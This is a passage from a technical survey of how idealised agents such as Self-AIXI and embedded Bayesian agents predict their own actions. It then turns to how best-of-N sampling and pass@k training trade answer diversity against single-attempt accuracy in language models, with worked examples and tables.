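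Wyeth describes a case in which this fails. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −90. AIXI would jump in, because it assumes that it will then choose to swim. Self-AIXI considers the probability s that it would swim, which makes jumping worth

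10s − 90(1 − s) = 100s − 90.

It jumps only if s is above 0.9. If it starts with an estimate of 0.8, it stays on its island and never finds out whether the estimate was right.

Its caution is sensible if the cold water does interfere with its limbs one time in five. AIXI would then lose 10 units on average by being confident. An agent that assumes it will act well can't account for interference with its later actions, but an agent that predicts its own actions may be wrong about what it would do in a situation it has never been in.

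Catt and colleagues give conditions under which Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI. One is that the agent's list of policies must include its own. They didn't construct such a list, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles. The other main condition is that the agent's predictions must be reasonable even after actions it wouldn't take. Nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition, and Wyeth thinks it practically assumes the conclusion. For the agent on the island, meeting this condition would amount to knowing that it would swim.

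### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way of making AIXI predict its own actions, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so each hypothesis predicts both what the agent will do and what it will see. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses under which that action was likely.

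This can stop it from learning a very simple environment. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and each percept copies the action before it. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes. But Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that joint AIXI's predictor can fail if an adversary picks the actions. The adversary looks at the predictor's probabilities and chooses actions that make it repeatedly give the correct percept a probability well short of 1, even though every percept still copies the last action.

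The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it averages over may never produce another symbol. *Normalising* the predictor means dividing each probability by their total. If 1 has probability 0.6 and 0 has probability 0.1, the normalised probability of 1 is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

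Since both results apply to the same sequence of actions, the original predictor's probability for the wrong percept must fall to zero. The rest of the missing probability must be for there being no next percept at all, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death.

The failure may never occur in practice, because joint AIXI picks its own actions. The adversary's sequence must be uncomputable, but an agent rewarded for every 1 might choose 1 every time, producing a string of ones that Solomonoff induction learns easily. However, the agent's policy is not among its own hypotheses, so the usual guarantees don't apply, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well.

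A reflective oracle removes this difficulty. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a predictor with such an oracle learns the copying rule however the actions are chosen. The proof considers a hypothesis that follows the rule for percepts and uses the predictor's probabilities for actions. Because this hypothesis is on the predictor's list, it can outperform the predictor by only a limited amount in total. The two make identical predictions about actions, so this limit applies entirely to their predictions about percepts.

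Kusum also extends the result to rules that involve chance, a question that remains open for the ordinary predictor. This would cover an agent whose record shows both what it intended and what it did. If its arm obeys nine times out of ten, the predictor's probability for obedience approaches 0.9, however strangely the agent chooses its commands. The expected number of times that its prediction is off by more than ε is at most

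(K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the predictor should be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times ever.

### When a choice is evidence about the universe

Meulemans and colleagues build on the same idea. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have hypotheses about whole *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. If w(λ | h) is the weight of universe λ after history h, then taking action a changes it to

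w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where ρ(a | h) is the average probability of a over all the universes. The next percept then changes the weights again in the usual way.

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its policy only on its actions, and its beliefs about its environment only on its percepts. But an embedded agent can learn about other agents from its own choice. Suppose it plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be an exact copy of it or a stranger who chooses by tossing a fair coin. In either case, the agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

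If it cooperates, its opponent will cooperate with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so cooperating is worth 2.25. If it defects, that probability is 0.25, so defecting is worth 1.75. It therefore cooperates, as evidential decision theory recommends. An agent that didn't treat its choice as evidence would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting.

Ortega and colleagues warned that treating one's own actions as evidence can lead to self-delusion. Suppose an embedded agent has to find a prize in one of two boxes, and thinks there is an even chance that hidden knowledge guides its choices. If it picks box 1, it will expect to find the prize there with probability 0.75, although the true chance is one half. If the box is empty, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that hidden knowledge guides its choices. The model in Ortega and colleagues' example, by contrast, had no hypothesis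 on which its choices were uninformed, so it had no alternative to adopt.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives positive weight to the universe the agent is in. That universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on the prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe it has to include. They construct suitable priors with reflective oracles and with a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that the programs on its own list can query. The agent must also give every possible history some probability, because otherwise it could not work out what would follow from an action it was certain not to take.

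Accurate predictions don't guarantee good actions. The theorem covers only the history that actually occurs, so an agent that always stays on its island can predict everything that happens there and still be wrong about what would happen if it entered the water. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. They need further conditions to show that those beliefs are also right about how similar the agents are.

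How an embedded agent plans also matters. One version, like AIXI, looks all the way ahead and assumes that it will choose the best action at every step. It ignores its predictions of its own actions when it plans, so it can't use them to foresee that something will interfere with its later choices. Another version, like Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead and relies on its predictions of what it will do after that.

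### Trusting oneself

Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* combines a reflective oracle, a single distribution over actions and percepts, and planning one step ahead. Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, self-reflective AIXI's prior is within a constant factor of a suitable prior for Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that its actions and its environment are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they are not.

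Self-reflective AIXI can learn to avoid rooms where radiation makes it misbehave, if its record shows the executed actions. But it chooses its current action as if it were certain to carry it out. At a panel that always swaps its levers, it learns that opening the left gate pays $10, so it pulls the left lever, which opens the right gate. Wyeth considers this fairly reasonable, since a theory of choice should identify the action the agent wants to take effect. However, the agent would get $2 on every pull, while hardened AIXI would get $10 on every pull after the first. Self-reflective AIXI resembles Empirical Sarsa in this respect.

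Wyeth tried to prove that an agent of this kind does nearly as well as a perfect planner if it trusts itself enough. The theorem was for a deterministic environment and an agent that gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it is in that environment and will go on choosing in the same way. For any chosen ε, the agent's policy was supposed to be within ε of optimal if δ is small enough. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take, and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

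The two islands illustrate the gap. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it chooses by its usual rule and would swim if it were in the water. It gives the remaining 1% to a fault that would make it jump in and sink. If its usual rule leads it to stay, jumping has zero probability under the 99% hypothesis. When the agent works out what would follow if it jumped, only the fault is left, so it values jumping at −90. It therefore stays, as the 99% hypothesis predicted, and gives up 10 units while almost certain that it chooses well.

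Randomising can help here. Suppose the agent's usual rule includes a one-in-ten chance of jumping. The probability that it is working properly, given that it jumps, is then

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.91,

so jumping is worth about 0.8, which is better than staying. With a chance of only one in fifty, jumping would still look bad. The linearity argument doesn't apply, because what the agent expects to follow from jumping depends on how likely its policy makes it to jump. But if the agent really would sink, a one-in-ten chance of jumping costs it 9 units on average.

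An agent doesn't have to randomise its choices if noise in carrying them out makes it try every action. Wyeth argues that if this interference always leaves every action a fixed minimum chance of taking effect, the agent eventually values all its actions correctly and chooses nearly the best one.

### Never seeing what one did

These agents all learn from a record that includes their actions. An agent that never observes its executed actions can record only the actions it intended, and what it can learn then depends on whether it still sees its rewards.

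| Agent | With rewards visible | With rewards hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampler with a reflective oracle | Learns which commands pay | Keeps exploring without learning which commands pay |
| Self-AIXI | Learns what its commands lead to, and predicts its later commands | Learns to predict its commands, but not what they earn |
| Joint AIXI | Can learn what its commands lead to if normalised and the results are deterministic | May treat its commands as evidence about the fault |
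| Embedded Bayesian agent or self-reflective AIXI | Learns what follows from the commands it gives | May treat its commands as evidence about the fault |

When self-reflective AIXI can see its rewards, it may even do better if it can't see which action took effect. At the panel that always swaps its levers, its record would show that the left lever pays $2 and, once it had tried the right lever, that the right one pays $10. Q-learning improved in the same way when it recorded levers instead of gates.

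The convergence theorems still apply when rewards are hidden, but only to what the agent records, so they don't imply that the agent will ever learn which of its actions take effect.

The last two rows of the table carry a further risk, because the agent can treat its own choices as evidence about its situation. On the panel with silent gates and hidden payments, the wires are crossed with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent thinks that careless factories produce both crossed wires and erratic programs, so it expects to pull the left lever 90% of the time if the wires are straight and 50% of the time if they are crossed. After it pulls left once, its probability for crossed wires falls from 0.1 to 0.05/0.86, or about 0.06. After ten left pulls it is about 0.0003, although the agent has observed nothing except its own choices. It now values the left lever at almost $10 and would turn down a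 sure $9.50. An agent that treated its choices as interventions would still value the lever at $9.20 and take the $9.50.

The embedded agent's inference is sound if the link between wiring and programs is real. But if the agent pulls left only because left looks better, it would do so whatever the wiring, so its choices are no evidence about the wiring. A prior with a grain of truth includes universes where this is the case, and they gain weight each time the agent pulls left. The agent's probability for crossed wires then moves towards the prior probability of crossed wires within those universes, and no percept will ever correct that value.

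## Producing several outputs when only one is used (2020s)

In best-of-N sampling, a language model independently generates N answers to the same question, and an outside process chooses which one to pass on to the user. The model has no information about which answer will be chosen. Depending on how the process chooses, the model may have good reason to vary its answers, even if it gets no feedback afterwards and so can't learn from the variation.

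### How the selection rule decides

The following numbers are a made-up illustration. A question has two possible answers. Given everything the model has to go on, A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The model draws twice, and gives A with probability q each time. If the draws agree, the user gets that answer. If they differ, the outside process passes on the right one with probability r. The user gets the right answer with probability

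0.6q² + 0.4(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)r.

If the process picks a draw at random, r is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is linear in q, as it is for any identical copies whose actions don't affect which of them counts. The model should therefore always answer A, which succeeds 60% of the time. Answering A with probability 0.6, to match the posterior, succeeds only 52% of the time.

Suppose that a checker always selects a right answer when there is one, so r is 1. Always answering A still succeeds 60% of the time, because both answers are the same. Matching the posterior fails only if both draws are wrong, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. It therefore succeeds 76% of the time, and no other value of q does better.

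For a less reliable checker, the best q is (r − 0.4)/(2r − 1) if r is above 0.6, and 1 otherwise.

| r | Best probability of A | Success at the best q | Success if matching | Success if always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

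Two A's succeed with probability 0.6 and a mixed pair succeeds with probability r, so the switch comes at r = 0.6. The model should randomise only if the checker is better than the model at picking between the two answers.

With many draws, even a fairly good checker can lose most of the benefit. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this with a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With a perfect checker choosing among 32 answers, 77.2% of the problems were solved. This fell to 53.1% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped at random, 28.7% when 30% were flipped, and 21.1% when half were flipped, which was no better than not selecting at all. A checker that looked only at the format of the answers did equally badly.

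*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula that explains the steep fall. If the process picks at random among the answers that the checker accepts, the chance of success is the probability that the checker accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a hard question are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, of the accepted answers are right, so drawing more answers can't raise the chance of success above 32%. With a perfect checker, 32 draws would succeed 81% of the time.

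### The best odds for more draws

Suppose again that the checker is perfect, and let p be the probability that A is right. With N draws, the model succeeds with probability

1 − p(1 − q)ᴺ − (1 − p)qᴺ.

This is highest when

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(N − 1)).

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, prove a limit on how confident the best policy can be. When there are only two answers, the limit reduces to this formula. For two draws the exponent is 1, so q equals p. As N grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the odds approach even.

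| Draws | Best q if p = 0.6 | Success | Best q if p = 0.9 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.760 | 0.90 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.879 | 0.75 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.970 | 0.63 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.999 | 0.56 | 0.999 |

With ten draws, a model that is 90% sure of A should still answer B 44% of the time. Answering A on one draw helps only if none of the other nine is A, which is very unlikely.

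Programmers usually use a setting called *temperature* to control how varied a model's answers are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the model's probabilities for whole answers match their chances of being right, the best odds between two answers are the odds at temperature N − 1. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) studies the harder case of text written one piece at a time, and derives a method that combines a temperature with a tilt towards continuations that the checker is likely to accept.

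With more than two answers, some may not be worth giving. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, study the same problem as a search by several people for a treasure hidden in one of many boxes. The searchers follow identical randomised rules and can't communicate. When each of k searchers opens one box, the best rule makes the probability that a searcher leaves a given box shut proportional to p^(−1/(k − 1)), capped at 1, where p is the probability that the treasure is in that box.

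Suppose two searchers each open one of three boxes, which have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of holding the treasure. Each searcher should open the first box with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.4 and the third never. They then find the treasure 63% of the time, compared with 61% if they match these probabilities and 50% if both always open the first box. With a third searcher, each should open the third box about 12% of the time.

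### What coordinated draws would achieve

In the example with two answers and a perfect checker, if the model could base its answer on which draw it was producing, it could answer A on the first and B on the second and succeed every time without randomising. Independent random draws are an imperfect substitute for this coordination because both give the same answer 52% of the time.

Korman and Rodeh measure how much a lack of coordination slows a search that continues until someone finds the treasure. If all the boxes are equally likely and there are many searchers, uncoordinated searchers take about twice as long as coordinated ones, even if each avoids boxes it has already opened. But uncoordinated searchers are less vulnerable to breakdowns. If each searcher has its own list of boxes and one breaks down, the others may never open the box with the treasure.

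Draws can also share randomness. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier methods that do this, including one that links the draws without changing the probabilities of any single draw. In the example, a computer could pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and have the first draw give A if u is below 0.6. The second draw would apply the same rule to u + 0.5 if u is below 0.5, and to u − 0.5 otherwise. Each draw would still give A 60% of the time, but the two would differ 80% of the time instead of 48%. With a perfect checker, the success rate would rise from 76% to 92%.

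Other methods give the model some information about the other answers. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) steers each new answer away from those already in the batch. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) first asks the model for a list of broad directions, then divides the draws evenly among those directions and runs all the draws at once. It notes that coordination adds overhead, such as extra calls to the model, which can cancel much of the advantage of drawing in parallel.

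### Training for a single attempt

Developers usually train language models as if each answer were the only one. This favours the policy that does best on a single attempt, even if a checker will later choose among many. Researchers track the difference with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give direct answers to competition maths problems. Over four passes through the training data, the share of new problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the share it solved at least once in about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%. They attribute the fall to overconfidence. A model that is certain of its answers to two questions but right about only one scores 50% however often it tries. A model that gives the right answer to each question 10% of the time scores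 worse at first, but has a higher expected score by the seventh attempt.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, used it to train a model to write programs, rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed. Pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a model with 14 billion parameters: pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do and adds no new abilities. One experiment that cost about three dollars is weak support for such a broad conclusion. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) cites work on both sides, including a finding of this pattern for six training methods and an argument that long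 training on varied problems extends what a model can solve.

The loss of variety can be large. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed a small model on problems with many valid solutions. While its pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold, the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Variety fell most in how the solutions began. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that much of the loss comes late in training, when pass@1 is hardly improving, so stopping earlier might avoid some of it.

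But less variety doesn't always lower pass@k. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, compared two training methods and found that the wording of one method's correct answers was 15% less varied, yet neither method had consistently higher pass@8 or pass@32 on GSM8K. A checker needs draws that differ in correctness, which rewording the same answer doesn't provide.

Training without an answer key can be especially harmful. One method rewards the model for giving the answer that most of its own sampled answers agree on. In experiments reported in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), this raised pass@1 on a set of competition problems only from 10.4% to 10.8%, but cut pass@k from 35.5% to 14.9%. A simple change to the objective to favour pass@k recovered it only to 27.0%, because the majority answer was often wrong.

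### Training for the best of several

If a checker will choose among the answers, developers can train for that instead. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) introduced some of the first methods for doing this and found that their models learned to mix the answers that looked best with more varied ones.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, do this by changing how much credit each answer gets. Their program draws 16 answers to a problem and considers every group of k. In the version they used for their main experiments, a right answer gets credit only for the groups in which it is the only right one. If k is 8 and one of the 16 answers is right, that answer gets 0.5. If eight are right, each gets about 0.0006, and if ten or more are right, none gets any. The program therefore stops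 reinforcing answers that the model already gives often.

The same rule works for selfish searchers. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, prove that if a searcher keeps what it finds only when nobody else chose the same place, the only symmetric equilibrium is also the group's best shared strategy. In the example with two answers, if the other draw matches the posterior, a draw that gives A has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance of being the only right one, and a draw that gives B has the same chance, 0.4 × 0.6. Changing one draw's probabilities therefore doesn't raise its chance of being the only right one.

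Walder and Karkhanis trained two models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and tested them on new problems. They used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model and test | Pass@1, trained for k = 1 | Pass@1, trained for k = 8 | Pass@16, trained for k = 1 | Pass@16, trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, maths | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
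| Llama, maths | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On maths and programming, the models gained 5 to 11 points at pass@16 and lost 1.5 to 4 points at pass@1. On the puzzles, they gained on both measures. Ordinary training had stalled on the puzzles because the models almost never found a right answer to reinforce, and varied attempts found more. This usual benefit of exploring with feedback is separate from the benefit of giving a checker more answers to choose from. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that better exploration can improve what a model does on a single attempt. Walder and Karkhanis got both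 benefits on maths by training for k = 8 at first and for k = 1 later. Their model did better on several attempts than one trained for k = 1 throughout, and no worse on a single attempt.

Chen and colleagues changed the training objective differently, so that a problem has little further influence on training once the model's probability of giving the right answer is well above 1/N. In a test where the model wrote out its reasoning, training for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. Walder and Karkhanis's method could already handle partial rewards, and Bagirov and colleagues extended it to answers drawn from a slightly older version of the model. They improved the expected score of the best answer by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods.

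### Why a single attempt can get worse

It may seem obvious that training for several attempts will make a single attempt worse, but on any one problem the two goals agree. Making the right answer more probable raises both pass@1 and pass@k. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that the conflict arises between problems, because a change to the model that helps with one can hurt another. Training for pass@k gives a problem that the model solves with probability p a weight of

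k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

For k = 8, this is about 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. If changes that help with hard problems hurt performance on easy ones, pass@k can rise while pass@1 falls.

The example with two answers is an extreme case of this. Many questions look the same to the model, but 60% have the answer A and 40% have the answer B, so the model has to answer A with the same probability q on all of them. If q starts at 0.8, training for one attempt will raise it, because more of the questions have the answer A. Training for two attempts will lower it, because each A question gets a weight of 0.4 and each B question a weight of 1.6. When q reaches 0.6, pass@2 has risen from 72% to 76% and pass@1 has fallen from 56% to 52%.

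Barakat and colleagues observed the conflict in a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. Over 500 steps of training to improve pass@8, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. Early in training, the direction that would most improve pass@8 began to point away from the one that would most improve pass@1.

They note that pass@1 still matters in practice, because a service may lack the time or money for several attempts, or have no reliable checker for some questions. The model may be unsure whether anything will select among its answers. In the example, suppose a perfect checker is available with probability c, and otherwise the user gets a draw picked at random. On average, r is then (1 + c)/2. The model should start giving some B answers when c is above 0.2, because r is then above 0.6. If c is 0.5, it should answer A 70% of the time.
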